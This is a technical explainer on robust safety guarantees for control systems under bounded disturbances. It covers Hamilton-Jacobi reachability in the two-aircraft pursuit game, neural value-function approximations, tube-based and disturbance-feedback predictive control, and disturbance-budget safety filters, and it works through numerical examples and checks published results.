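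Compared with that assumption, a non-anticipative pursuer also knows the evader's current turn rate. The extra knowledge can only lower V, so it can make the unsafe set too large but never too small. Giving the same advantage to the evader instead produces a second value, which is at least as high. The two values are equal under the Isaacs condition:

max_u min_w p·f(x, u, w) = min_w max_u p·f(x, u, w) for every state x and every vector p.

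This condition holds whenever the control and the disturbance enter f in separate terms. In the two-aircraft game, u and w are never multiplied together, so each player's best turn is the same whether or not it knows the other's. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) lists the condition as an assumption, but it already follows because the paper's two inputs enter separately.

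The condition fails, for example, for a motor whose wiring may be reversed. Let dx/dt = uw, where the control u and the disturbance w are each −1 or +1. The disturbance can always push x down if w can depend on u, but the controller can always push x up if u can depend on w.

The order of moves did matter in the running example of the earlier sections, although its inputs were also separate. With a disturbance of up to 3 and a control of up to 4, no policy based only on the state could guarantee safety for four steps. In the continuous system dx/dt = x + u + w with the same limits on the inputs, the policy u = −4x keeps |x| ≤ 1 for ever without using w, because the control responds before the disturbance can do damage. A computer that updates the control at intervals gives the disturbance time to act between updates, so part of the disturbance's advantage returns in practice.

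### Unknown constants

The disturbance can also stand for a parameter that the designer doesn't know, such as the mass of an aircraft. But the equation lets w jump at every instant, even when the parameter it stands for is constant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their method may therefore be excessively pessimistic for constant or slowly changing parameters.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the spring's stiffness is unknown but within 10 per cent of its nominal value. Every swing is equally wide if the stiffness is constant, but if it can jump, the worst-case signal makes the spring soft while the weight moves outwards and stiff while it moves back. Each half-swing is then √(1.1/0.9), or about 1.106, times as wide as the one before, so the width doubles after seven half-swings. Given enough time, the width in the analysis exceeds any limit,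 even though the real spring has constant stiffness and its swings never get wider than the first full one.

Treating the stiffness as an extra, constant state variable removes the jumps, but it makes the computation larger and lets the policy depend on the stiffness, which the controller may not be able to measure.

### Accuracy and the air traffic trial

The two-aircraft game is useful for testing because its solution was already known. In 1972, A. W. Merz worked out the optimal manoeuvres for identical vehicles. They consist of a few segments. In each, either both vehicles turn at full rate, in the same or opposite directions, or the pursuer flies straight while the evader turns. Researchers can use these segments to calculate points on the boundary of the unsafe set almost to the precision of the computer. Mitchell calls the solution "almost analytic" because one curve, where the left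 and right escapes meet, requires solving equations numerically.

Mitchell and colleagues solved their equation on a grid, extending the horizon until the unsafe set stopped growing, and compared the result with about 240,000 of these points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3 per cent of a cell. The errors can go in either direction because the numerical scheme is designed for accuracy, not to guarantee that the unsafe set is large enough. The proof applies to the exact solution, so a careful user would add a margin of at least one cell to the computed set.

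They also summarise a trial on recorded air traffic from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they played the game twice, with each aircraft in turn as the evader, using unsafe sets computed in advance for a range of realistic speeds and turn rates. A pair counted as a conflict if either aircraft was inside the other's unsafe set. In one case, an aircraft flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the unsafe set of another arriving in San Francisco from Philadelphia, and the air traffic controller resolved the conflict by telling the second aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet.

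In about 1,600 such examples, the method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms, which is few for a method that assumes the other pilot wants to collide. The paper doesn't give the number of real conflicts, so it is unclear how often an alarm is right. The trial tested only detection. No pilot in the recordings was trying to cause a collision, and no aircraft flew the computed escape.

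### The cost of a grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables, while four or five were slow but feasible. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 points per variable for the two-aircraft game, or about 530,000 in total. At the same resolution, the version with all six variables would need 282 billion points, and a single copy of V would take more than two terabytes. A quadrotor model with 13 variables would need about 6 × 10^24 points.

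Faster computers don't help much against growth of this kind, so most of the gains have come from removing variables. Relative coordinates reduced the aircraft game from six variables to three. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes methods that split some systems into smaller ones that can be solved separately, which gave exact sets for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. Another method treats a state variable as a disturbance. Mitchell does this with the relative heading, which leaves only the two position variables. The pursuer can then take the best heading for it at each moment, regardless of its turn rate. The result is safe to use but more conservative, for much the same reason as with the unknown constant.

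### Neural approximations

A neural network can represent V without a grid. In DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, the network estimates V from a state and a time. Training draws random states and times and inserts the network's derivatives there into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. It then adjusts the network to reduce the residual, which is the amount by which the equation's left-hand side differs from zero. Training starts with short horizons and gradually moves to longer ones. It needs no simulation or known solution, but the training signal can be weak. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Contract2Reach* that such solvers are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Their alternative solves one time slice after another, backwards from the end, but only for systems without a disturbance.

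*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated games to DeepReach. From a random state, the method tries many control sequences against a disturbance that follows the gradient of the current network. It keeps the best sequence and searches again around it, repeating this several times. The smallest margin along the best trajectory becomes a target value for the network. The method then swaps the roles and searches for the most damaging disturbance against a control that follows the gradient. These targets can be too high or too low, since the search may miss the best sequence and the opponent's policy is only as good as the network.

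One test of MADR was a six-variable pursuit game between two small wheeled robots, with a horizon of three seconds. The game is essentially the two-aircraft game in absolute coordinates, so a grid solution was available for comparison. The true unsafe set filled 7.51 per cent of the region examined, while MADR's filled 7.82 per cent and DeepReach's filled 4.60 per cent. ISAACS, which trains a controller and an adversary by reinforcement learning, produced a set that filled 0.37 per cent.

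Teoh and colleagues also report overlap scores of 0.997, 0.969 and 0.928 between the three methods' solutions and the true one, which make the methods look much closer in accuracy than they are. The scores are consistent with the volumes only if they measure the overlap of the safe regions, which make up most of the space. The volumes alone imply that the overlap of the unsafe sets can't exceed 0.96, 0.61 and 0.05.

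From 100 starting states that were safe but close to the boundary, the grid-based pursuer caught the MADR evader 17 times, the ISAACS evader 60 times and the DeepReach evader 71 times. It also caught the grid-based evader 10 times, although in theory it should never have done so.

The larger tests had no exact solution for comparison. In simulated flights of a 13-variable quadrotor past a pillar, with worst-case wind forces and torques, MADR kept 98.9 per cent of 100,000 trajectories safe, compared with 86.6 per cent for ISAACS. In a one-second game between two drones with 20 variables in total, no pursuer tested caught the MADR evader in more than 7 per cent of runs. The researchers then flew small real drones against each other and against a humanoid robot steered by a person. The robot's knee occasionally hit the drone. They also ran the wheeled robots for up to 500 seconds, using the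 value function for a three-second horizon. Against the grid-based pursuer, the MADR evader lasted 15 seconds on average, compared with 31 for the grid-based evader and 11 for DeepReach.

### Unsafe states classified as safe

A network's estimate is exact only if the residual is zero at every state and time, which never happens in practice. If the estimate is too low, the safety filter intervenes unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the filter may treat an unsafe state as safe. Ordinary training penalises both errors equally. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal safety guarantees to future work.

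Givens and colleagues measured the consequences in the three-variable aircraft game, with a grid solution as the reference. They used each network as a safety filter for an evader that otherwise flew straight. They started only from states that the grid solution classified as safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision.

| Filter | Unsafe states classified as safe | Collisions when the pursuer heads for the evader | Collisions when the pursuer follows a learned worst-case policy |
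|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| MADR | 2.66% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| ConDR | 0.09% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Against the learned pursuer, the MADR filter prevented only about a fifth of the collisions. The comparison may be unfair to MADR, which did better than DeepReach in its own tests. Givens and colleagues trained all the networks for 15,000 epochs and gave MADR 500 simulated states at a time, whereas Teoh and colleagues had used 150,000 epochs and a set of 20,000 states for their six-variable game. Still, a user with only the trained network could not have determined how many unsafe states it missed.

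ConDR, Givens and colleagues' method, trains the network to err on the safe side. The network's estimate can never exceed the current margin ℓ, and training pushes the residual past zero by a small amount ε in the safe direction. The exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true V and at most ετ below it. The shift also makes the method somewhat tolerant of model error. When the researchers made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the model, collision rates stayed about the same until the relative change in speed reached roughly ε. But the trained network only approximates the shifted solution, and in the six-variable version, 7.8 per cent of the runs against the learned pursuer still ended in a collision.

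After training, the result can be certified if the residual is shown never to exceed δ on the unsafe side. The true unsafe set for a horizon T then lies within the states where the ConDR estimate is at most δT. Givens and colleagues estimate δ from 200,000 random points, which gives 99.9 per cent confidence that the bound holds on 99 per cent of the sampled space. The bound may fail on up to 1 per cent of that space, and a worst-case disturbance could drive the system there. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that searches for wrongly classified states during training and uses them to correct the network. The resulting filter had no safety violations in real autonomous racing experiments, but the search is also probabilistic.

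Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, require a bound that holds everywhere. They study games with both random noise and an adversary, and check the residual with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers so that one evaluation covers every state in a small box. They have completed this certification for a game with one state variable, but their networks for the two-aircraft game and a quadrotor so far provide only candidates for certification.

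## A predictive controller that plans for bounded disturbances

Model predictive control avoids the grid by planning only from the system's current state. At each step, the controller measures the state, uses a model to plan the controls for the next N steps, applies the first, and discards the rest. Planning from a single state makes systems with a dozen or more state variables manageable, but the computer has to finish each plan before the next control is due. Each planning problem must also have a solution within the limits, or the controller will have no control to apply.

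### One plan for every disturbance

The simplest way to allow for disturbances is to look for one sequence of controls that respects the limits under every disturbance signal. Like the fixed plan in the running example, this can fail where feedback succeeds easily. Take the integrator

x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k + w_k, with |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 3 and |w| ≤ 1.

If the state starts at zero, the policy u_k = −x_k keeps it within 1 of zero forever. But three disturbances can spread the state over a range 6 wide, and the permitted range is only 4 wide. No three-step plan exists, so the planner stops before applying any control. With the shorter horizon N = 2, the same planner finds a plan at every step and keeps the system safe forever.

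In 1998, P. O. M. Scokaert and D. Q. Mayne proposed min-max feedback predictive control, which makes a separate plan for each extreme disturbance sequence. Any two plans must use the same control inputs until their disturbance sequences differ, because the controller can't tell the sequences apart before then. For a linear system with convex constraints, planning for the extreme sequences is enough because every other sequence is a weighted average of them.

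For the integrator with N = 3, this means one value of u_0, two of u_1 and four of u_2. In general, a plan of N steps contains 2^N − 1 controls, more than a million at N = 20. If the disturbance has two components, each with its own limits, it has four extreme values per step, and a plan of 21 steps contains about 1.5 trillion controls.

### A tube around one plan

Tube control uses a single plan and adds a feedback rule that keeps the real state near it. Mayne, Seron and Raković set out a widely used version in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005). The running example, x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k with |x| ≤ 10, |u| ≤ 4 and b = 1, is enough to illustrate each part.

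The plan is a nominal trajectory, which follows the model without disturbances: z_(k+1) = 2z_k + v_k. The real control adds a correction in proportion to the error e_k = x_k − z_k. With u_k = v_k − 1.5e_k, subtracting one equation from the other gives

e_(k+1) = 0.5e_k + w_k.

This equation does not contain the plan, so the designer can bound the error once, in advance. If |e_k| is at most 2, then |e_(k+1)| is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. An error that starts in the interval |e| ≤ 2 therefore stays in it, however many disturbances occur. This interval is the error set, and the tube is the nominal trajectory with the interval around each point.

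The plan must leave room for the error. The correction may need up to 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 4 units of control, which leaves 1 unit for v, and z must stay within 8 of zero instead of 10. The plan must also end in a terminal set, where the nominal system can stay within these tightened limits forever. Here that set is |z| ≤ 1, because one unit of control can just hold z = 1 (2 × 1 − 1 = 1). The controller accepts any state within 2 of such a z, so it certifies |x| ≤ 3, the largest set in which any policy can keep this system.

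For example, from x = 2.5 the planner can choose z = 0.5 and v = −1. The error is 2, so the real control is −1 − 3 = −4 and the next state lies between 0 and 2. The next nominal state is 0, so the error is again at most 2.

The choice of error feedback matters:

| Error feedback | Error radius | Control it may need | Control left for the plan | Certified distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
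| −1.2e | 5 | 6 | none | none |
| −1.5e | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| −2e | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| −2.2e | 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Feedback of −1.2e is stable, but it removes errors so slowly that they can build up to 5. Correcting an error of 5 takes 6 units of control, and the motor can supply only 4. Feedback stronger than −2e overshoots, so part of each correction becomes a new error. Any gain from 4/3 to 2 certifies every state with |x| ≤ 3. This range is wide partly because the example has only one state variable.

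The bound b may also have to cover model error, as in the tube designs that Schoellig and colleagues describe. Suppose the coefficient 2 in the running example may be wrong by 0.05. Over the whole permitted range of x, this error can add as much as 0.5 to the disturbance. With b = 1.5, the feedback −1.5e would need 4.5 units of control, which is more than is available, so the design fails. But within |x| ≤ 3 the model error adds at most 0.15, so b can be 1.15. The same feedback then certifies the interval |x| ≤ 2.85. The smaller bound is justified because the state never leaves this interval, which lies within |x| ≤ 3.

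### Why there is always a next plan

If the planner finds a plan at the current step, at least one acceptable plan also exists at the next step. After the controller applies the first control, the real state lies within the error set around z_1, whatever the disturbance was, so the rest of the old plan is still usable from z_1. This remainder is one step too short, but it ends in the terminal set, and one more control can extend it while keeping the planned state in that set. The same argument applies at every later step.

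Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. With it, an N-step plan guarantees safety at all later times, provided that a plan exists at the start. The argument depends on letting the planner choose where the nominal trajectory starts, as Mayne, Seron and Raković do. If the new plan had to start at the measured state, the old plan would no longer qualify.

*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes another common version, in which the plan starts at the measured state. The error is then zero at first, and the limits on the plan tighten gradually as disturbances accumulate in the prediction. In the running example with feedback −1.5e, this constraint-tightening controller lets the plan use up to 4 units of control at the first step, then 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375, approaching 1. It needs its own suitable terminal set.

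The strength of the argument depends on the terminal set. *Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (2026) estimates that set from data, and its guarantee that a next plan exists holds with confidence 1 − δ. The paper also gives a more cautious terminal set, which accepts fewer states but restores the deterministic guarantee.

### A numerical case with two state variables

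Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, apply the method to a double integrator, which is roughly a cart whose motor changes its speed:

x_1 becomes x_1 + x_2 + u + w_1, and x_2 becomes x_2 + u + w_2.

The position x_1 may not exceed 1.85 and the speed x_2 may not exceed 2. The control is limited to 2.4 in either direction and each disturbance to 0.5. The planning horizon is 21 steps.

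To correct the error at each step, the controller finds the smallest sequence of recent disturbances that would explain it and applies a fixed combination of them, rather than a fixed multiple of the error. A linear program, solved in advance, sets the coefficients so that the error set uses up as little of the state and control limits as possible.

The printed coefficients imply that the error never exceeds 0.925 in position and 1 in speed, exactly half of each limit. The feedback needs at most 0.88 of the 2.4 units of control, leaving 1.52 for the plan. Each disturbance no longer affects the error by the fifth step after it occurs. During operation, the controller solves a quadratic program only slightly larger than the one for a system without disturbances, and far smaller than one with 1.5 trillion controls. However, it minimises the cost of the nominal trajectory, whereas a min-max controller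 would minimise the worst-case cost.

An error set of the wrong shape can waste much of this room. *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis* (2019) tests another tube method on a double integrator with model errors as well as disturbances. The method can resize the tube at each step, but the designer fixes its shape. With one preset shape, the predicted sets grew until no plan existed for horizons longer than seven steps, but with an invariant set as the shape, plans existed for long horizons too. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) adapts the tube and the error feedback together for linear systems whose model comes partly from data.

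### Planning the reactions as well

An obvious improvement is to optimise the feedback gains together with the plan at every step, but the direct formulation of this problem is hard to solve. Goulart and Kerrigan (2005), in *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints*, show why with the integrator x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k + w_k, now with limits only on the control (|u| ≤ 3) and the disturbance (|w| ≤ 1).

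Start at zero with u_0 = 0, and let u_1 = a x_1 and u_2 = c x_2. Then x_1 = w_0 and x_2 = (1 + a)w_0 + w_1, so

u_2 = c(1 + a)w_0 + c w_1.

The control limits hold for every disturbance signal if |a| ≤ 3 and |c(1 + a)| + |c| ≤ 3. The second condition contains the product of a and c because the later gain acts on a state that the earlier gain has changed. The pairs a = −1, c = 3 and a = 3, c = 0.6 both satisfy it, but their average, a = 1 and c = 1.8, would need 5.4 units of control, which exceeds the limit of 3. The set of acceptable gains is therefore non-convex, and a solver that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck in one part of it.

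The way out is to make each control depend on past disturbances instead of past states. The controller can work these out after the fact, since each disturbance is the difference between the state it predicted and the state it measured. With u_1 = m_10 w_0 and u_2 = m_20 w_0 + m_21 w_1, the conditions become

|m_10| ≤ 3 and |m_20| + |m_21| ≤ 3,

with no products. In these terms the two policies are (−1, 0, 3) and (3, 2.4, 0.6). Their average is (1, 1.2, 1.8), which needs exactly 3 units and is acceptable. In terms of states, this average is u_2 = 1.8x_2 − 2.4x_1. It needs a gain on the earlier state, which is the term that averaging a and c leaves out.

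The same reasoning works for any linear system. For a given disturbance signal, every future state and control is a linear function of the coefficients m and the planned controls v, so each linear limit rules out the policies on one side of a flat boundary. The set of policies that satisfy every limit for every signal is therefore convex. If the disturbance set has flat faces, finding an acceptable policy is a single linear program.

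Goulart and Kerrigan prove that the policies that are affine in past disturbances (a constant plus a weighted sum) are the same as those that are affine in the current and past states, so the change of variables excludes none of these policies. The change of variables dates back to 1974 work on stochastic programming. *Optimization over state feedback policies for robust control with constraints* (Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2006) develops it for predictive control.

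Setting all the coefficients to zero gives a fixed plan. The tube feedback −1.5e in the running example fixes the coefficients for each disturbance at −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 and so on. Optimising the coefficients allows the response to differ at each step, for instance to be weaker when the planned input already uses much of the motor's range.

For the double integrator with 21 steps, the optimiser now has to choose 420 coefficients and 21 planned controls. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the horizon N. According to *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints*, a solver that ignores the problem's structure takes time proportional to N^6 per iteration, so doubling the horizon multiplies that time by 64.

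The planned reactions must be affine to keep the problem convex, but sometimes only a non-affine reaction can satisfy the constraints. Suppose a system's limits require u_2 to be at least |w_0 + w_1| and at most 2 − |w_0 − w_1|, where both disturbances lie between −1 and 1. The policy u_2 = |w_0 + w_1| always satisfies these limits, but no affine policy does. An affine policy would have to give 2 when the disturbances are both 1 or both −1, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is −1. But the average of an affine function over two opposite corners of a square is its value at the centre, which can't be both 2 and 0.

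Scokaert and Mayne's separate plans would handle this case, though it is hard to say how often it matters in practice. The controller computes a new affine policy at every step, so the control it applies is generally a nonlinear function of the state, which recovers some of the lost generality.

### System level synthesis

In system level synthesis, a closely related formulation, the optimiser chooses how the state and the control respond to each disturbance. In the running example, under feedback −1.5e, a disturbance of 1 produces errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and corrections of −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 and so on. The errors add up to 2 and the magnitudes of the corrections add up to 3, which are the error radius and the control reserve found earlier.

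The two lists must fit the model, in which each error is twice the previous one plus the correction. This condition is linear, so the problem stays convex. Any pair of lists that satisfies it corresponds to a linear feedback law, which the controller can recover from the lists. An error of 1 followed by 0, with a single correction of −2, is another valid pair.

Writing the tube as a sum of responses also helps with nonlinear systems. The designer linearises the model along the nominal trajectory and treats the linearisation error as part of the disturbance. That error grows with the square of the distance from the trajectory, so doubling the tube's width quadruples the error it must allow for. If the designer optimises the trajectory too, the linear model changes with it and the problem is no longer convex.

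### A learned policy with a verified tube

In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) restore convexity by using a neural network to choose the trajectory. They train the network by reinforcement learning, against a second network that supplies the disturbances, to reach a small target set without entering the failure set. In operation, the filter simulates the task controller's proposed control without disturbances, then uses the network to steer from the resulting state to the target.

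With the trajectory fixed, the filter uses system level synthesis to find the feedback with the best worst-case margin around it. The rest works like model predictive shielding. The filter accepts the proposed control if the whole tube avoids failure and ends in the target, where a simple controller can keep the state. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed.

The safety guarantee therefore does not depend on the network. A badly trained network produces trajectories that fail the check, which makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. This is an advantage over filters that rely directly on a neural estimate of the safety value function. The guarantee still requires correct bounds on the disturbances and the model's curvature, and a first plan that passes the check.

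Li and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on an upright pendulum that has to stay within 60 degrees of vertical. They planned 25 steps of 0.05 seconds from each point of a 40 × 60 grid of starting states. The states the filter accepted nearly filled the largest possible safe set, which they had computed separately by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. With a network trained only to reach the target as fast as possible, the filter accepted a much smaller set, even though the verification was the same.

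A robust predictive controller that optimised the trajectory and the feedback together covered almost exactly the largest set, but it was far slower:

| Method | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trajectory with verified tube | 0.14 s | 0.26 s |
| Robust predictive controller | 5.2 s | 42.2 s |
| Check that a robust plan exists | 4.4 s | 6.8 s |

The paper's stated difference in mean time is a factor of 40 to 50, but its own figures give factors of 36 and 30. Even the fast filter took almost three times as long as the 0.05 seconds between controls, so this implementation could not have controlled a real pendulum at that rate.

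### Landing a rocket in simulation

By 2025, faster solvers had made it practical to optimise the trajectory and the feedback together during operation. At each step, the controller in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) optimises a nominal trajectory of the nonlinear model, the responses to disturbances, and a bound on how far the state can be from that trajectory. The bound determines how much linearisation error the tube must contain.

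The controller also has a proof of recursive feasibility, which earlier nonlinear versions of system level synthesis generally lacked. A new trajectory through the measured state would have a different linearisation, so the old tube would no longer be valid. The controller can instead keep the old trajectory and add a linear correction that starts from the measured deviation. The corrected plan fits inside the old tube, and a terminal set around the landing point completes the plan.

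The main test is a simulated rocket with steerable thrust, 17 state variables and 4 controls. The controller plans 15 steps of 50 milliseconds each, or three quarters of a second ahead. Each update took 19.7 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, and only 1 millisecond of that was for the disturbance feedback. Most of the rest was spent computing the nominal trajectory, which an ordinary predictive controller would also have to do. With 30 steps, the total rises to about 60 milliseconds, which is too slow for this rocket. On a processor built for spacecraft, computing the trajectory alone took 2.8 seconds for 10 steps.

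The simulated rocket landed upright and stayed within its limits. A comparison controller, which treated the limits as penalties in its objective function, exceeded them by a wide margin and oscillated.

The safety proof does not cover this landing, however, because Leeman and colleagues left out parts it relies on to make the controller quick to set up. They ignored the linearisation error, omitted the terminal constraints and the linear correction, and ran only one solver iteration per step. They tested the full formulation on a cart with a pole, where they planned 10 steps ahead with a much slower general-purpose solver and estimated the curvature bound from samples. The landing is still evidence that planning with disturbance feedback works well and runs fast enough.

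*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends predictive planning to neural network models. It computes sets guaranteed to contain every state such a model can reach, with tests in up to 72 dimensions and experiments that include a real robot pushing a T-shaped object. Shen and Chou train the networks to keep these sets small, and the planner penalises action sequences that make them large. The planner uses a fixed sequence of actions, and the uncertainty in its planning problem is in the initial state, which is known only to within ε. With a new disturbance at every step, the possible states would again spread out and make fixed plans fail, unless the feedback controller beneath the planner removed that spread.

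## A quadruped near an obstacle: limits on total disturbance

The predictive controllers above guard against any disturbance that stays within a fixed bound at each step. This suits a steady wind better than an occasional bump. If a passer-by bumps into a walking robot once a minute, the bound must be as large as the bump, so the analysis allows for a bump of that size that could happen at every step. A filter designed this way keeps the robot far from anything it could hit, or finds no safe states.

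A disturbance budget instead limits the total disturbance over the whole horizon. LEAP-CBF, the September 2026 safety filter by So and colleagues, is designed for budgets of this kind. In their opening example, a four-legged robot walks close to a box. They model the robot as a vehicle that moves only in the direction it faces, so a disturbance has to turn it before it can cause a collision. This makes the robot hard to push into the box even though it is nearby, and the filter measures that difficulty.

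### The cheapest way to cause a failure

The filter relies on a fixed fallback policy. For each state x, the least-effort adversarial potential J(x) is the smallest total effort that drives the system from x into the failure set while the fallback is in control:

J(x) = the smallest possible ℓ(w_0) + ℓ(w_1) + ... up to the moment of failure.

So and colleagues replace the sum with an integral over continuous time. The designer chooses the effort function ℓ, which is never negative and is zero when there is no disturbance. With ℓ(w) = |w|, J measures the total push. With ℓ(w) = w², it measures energy, and if ℓ is 1 for every non-zero disturbance, it counts deviations. J is zero in the failure set and infinite where no disturbance can cause a failure. Its units are those of the disturbance, whereas a safety value based on signed distance measures only how close the system comes to failing.

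In the running example, x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k, let the fallback be u = −2x, cut off at ±4, and let ℓ(w) = |w|. From x = 0, the attack with the least total disturbance is a single push at the first step, because every later step doubles any disturbance the motor fails to cancel. A push of size a > 4 takes the state to a, then 2a − 4, 4a − 12 and 8a − 28. Setting each of these equal to the limit of 10 gives the least total push that forces an exit within one, two, three and four steps, respectively. The last column repeats the largest pointwise bound for which any state is safe.

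| Steps | Least total push that forces an exit | Largest push that a policy can survive at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 2.53 |
| for ever | 4 | 2 |

At the limit of 4, the brakes can only just hold the state, since 2 × 4 − 4 = 4. The system can therefore withstand a single push of 4, but sustained pushes only up to 2. With no time limit, J is 4 for |x| up to 2, falls as 8 − 2|x| between 2 and 4, and is zero beyond 4, where the state diverges without any further push.

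### Neither limit contains the other

Pushes of 2 that continue forever satisfy the pointwise bound b = 2 but eventually exceed any finite budget, while a single push of 3.9 stays within a budget of 4 but exceeds the pointwise bound.

Enlarging one limit until it covers the other can eliminate the guarantee. To cover the push of 3.9, the pointwise bound must be 3.9, and no policy can then guarantee even three steps. To cover three pushes of 2, the budget must be 6, which also allows a single push of 6 that takes the state to 6, 8 and then 12. So a controller that can withstand pushes of 2 forever has no three-step guarantee under a budget that covers only three of them.

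A good score on one measure is also weak evidence of a good score on the other. Suppose the fallback is −1.2x, again cut off at ±4. J is still 4 at x = 0, because a single push of 4 is still the successful attack with the smallest total disturbance. But this feedback, which was too weak for the tube design, lets a constant push of only 1 drive the state out of the limits at the tenth step.

A designer can also combine the two ideas. *Finite Horizon Backward Reachability Analysis and Control Synthesis for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) limits both the total energy of the disturbance and how fast it can be released. The energy used by time t may not exceed R²q(t), where q rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In the running example, a similar rule could limit total push to 6 over six steps, with one more unit becoming available at each step and unused units carrying over. The fallback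 −2x then keeps the state within 7 of zero. If all 6 units were available at the first step, using them at once would force an exit at the third.

### From effort to a safety filter

J certifies safety because J(x) is the least total effort a disturbance needs to make the system fail from state x while the fallback is in control. If J(x) is at least D and the disturbance's total effort stays below D, the system cannot fail under the fallback.

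The argument applies from any state where J is at least D, so the guarantee holds again once the system has recovered. In the running example, after a push of 3.9, the state goes from 3.9 to 3.8, 3.6, 3.2, 2.4 and 0.8. J is then back at 4, and the system can withstand another push of 3.9. A robot can therefore survive any number of bumps if they are far enough apart.

The simplest filter applies the task control while J is above D and the fallback otherwise. For the system to fail, J would have to fall from D to zero. After the last moment at which J equals D, only the fallback acts and the remaining total disturbance is less than D, so the same contradiction follows. This proof requires J to change continuously. When a computer updates the control at intervals, the system can cross the threshold between updates, as Borquez found for other filters. With D = 3 in the running example, J is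 3.2 at x = 2.4, so the filter would accept a task control of +4, which takes the state to 8.8, where recovery is impossible. A digital version has to check the next state before it applies the control.

To reduce chatter at the threshold, So and colleagues use J − D as a control barrier function for the undisturbed system. It qualifies because, when the fallback is in use, J cannot decrease unless the disturbance is nonzero. While J is above D, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. At or below D, it uses the fallback.

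Both filters hold the full D in reserve even after the disturbance has spent part of it. A third version keeps track of the effort A spent so far and requires only that J stay at or above D − A. It picks the control closest to the task control for which

(rate of change of J) + ℓ(w) ≥ −κ(J − D + A) for every disturbance w,

where κ is a positive constant. For many mechanical systems with quadratic effort, this is again a quadratic program. In the discrete running example with D = 3, the corresponding condition is that 2x + u, the next state without a disturbance, lies within 4 − (D − A) of zero. That distance is 1 at the start, and 3 once the disturbance has spent 2 units.

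The task controller thus gains freedom as the budget runs down. However, the filter must estimate the disturbance as it happens, and once the budget is gone, it leaves no margin for another disturbance. This version therefore suits a disturbance that actually has a single budget. In their main experiments, So and colleagues used the combination of barrier and fallback because it does not need a record of how much of the budget has been used.

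### Learning the potential

For most robots, nobody can work out J by hand. Standard reinforcement learning can estimate it because it is a sum over time, whereas the value functions in the aircraft game depend on the worst moment and need special update rules. So and colleagues first train an adversary to cause failure with as little total disturbance as possible. They then train the fallback, without disturbances, to avoid states from which a small total disturbance would cause failure. One round of this training was enough in all their experiments. Finally, they fix the fallback, retrain the adversary against it and fit the estimate of J. They use two classifiers to identify the extreme cases. A state from which the fallback fails without any disturbance gets the value zero, and a state from which the adversary cannot cause failure gets a large fixed value.

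The safety guarantee holds for the exact J but not for this learned approximation, as So and colleagues acknowledge. J is a minimum over all successful attacks, so an adversary that misses the minimizing attack overestimates J and makes the state look safer than it is. In the running example, an adversary limited to the one-step attack would give 10 at x = 0, where the true value is 4.

### Crowds, delays and a real quadruped

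The simulations compared LEAP-CBF with two learned filters based on signed distance, one of which accounted for a pointwise-bounded disturbance, and with two hand-designed barrier functions. Each filter ran 200 times in every configuration, with 20 safety thresholds and two settings for how fast the barrier could fall.

- **Steering noise.** A car at constant speed had to reach a goal past a round obstacle, with steering errors that persisted for about half a second. Among the configurations that were safe in at least 95 per cent of runs, LEAP-CBF reached the goal fastest as the noise grew. It passed close to the obstacle when its heading made a collision hard to cause.
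- **A crowd.** A robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to cross 12 metres through five agents that normally moved at 0.9. Agents that came near it could briefly swerve towards it. LEAP-CBF gave a better trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing than any pointwise bound tested. Small bounds gave too little protection, and large ones kept the robot from making progress.
- **Delayed motors.** Six agents had to swap places while their acceleration lagged behind their commands, which had not happened in training. LEAP-CBF again had the best trade-off. The filter with a pointwise bound was competitive at moderate delays but got much worse at long ones.

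Only the crowd test has disturbances like the brief, strong ones in the theory. Steering noise and motor delay act throughout a run, so their total effort keeps growing and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. The good results under noise and delay are evidence that J is useful in practice, but the budget theorem does not explain them.

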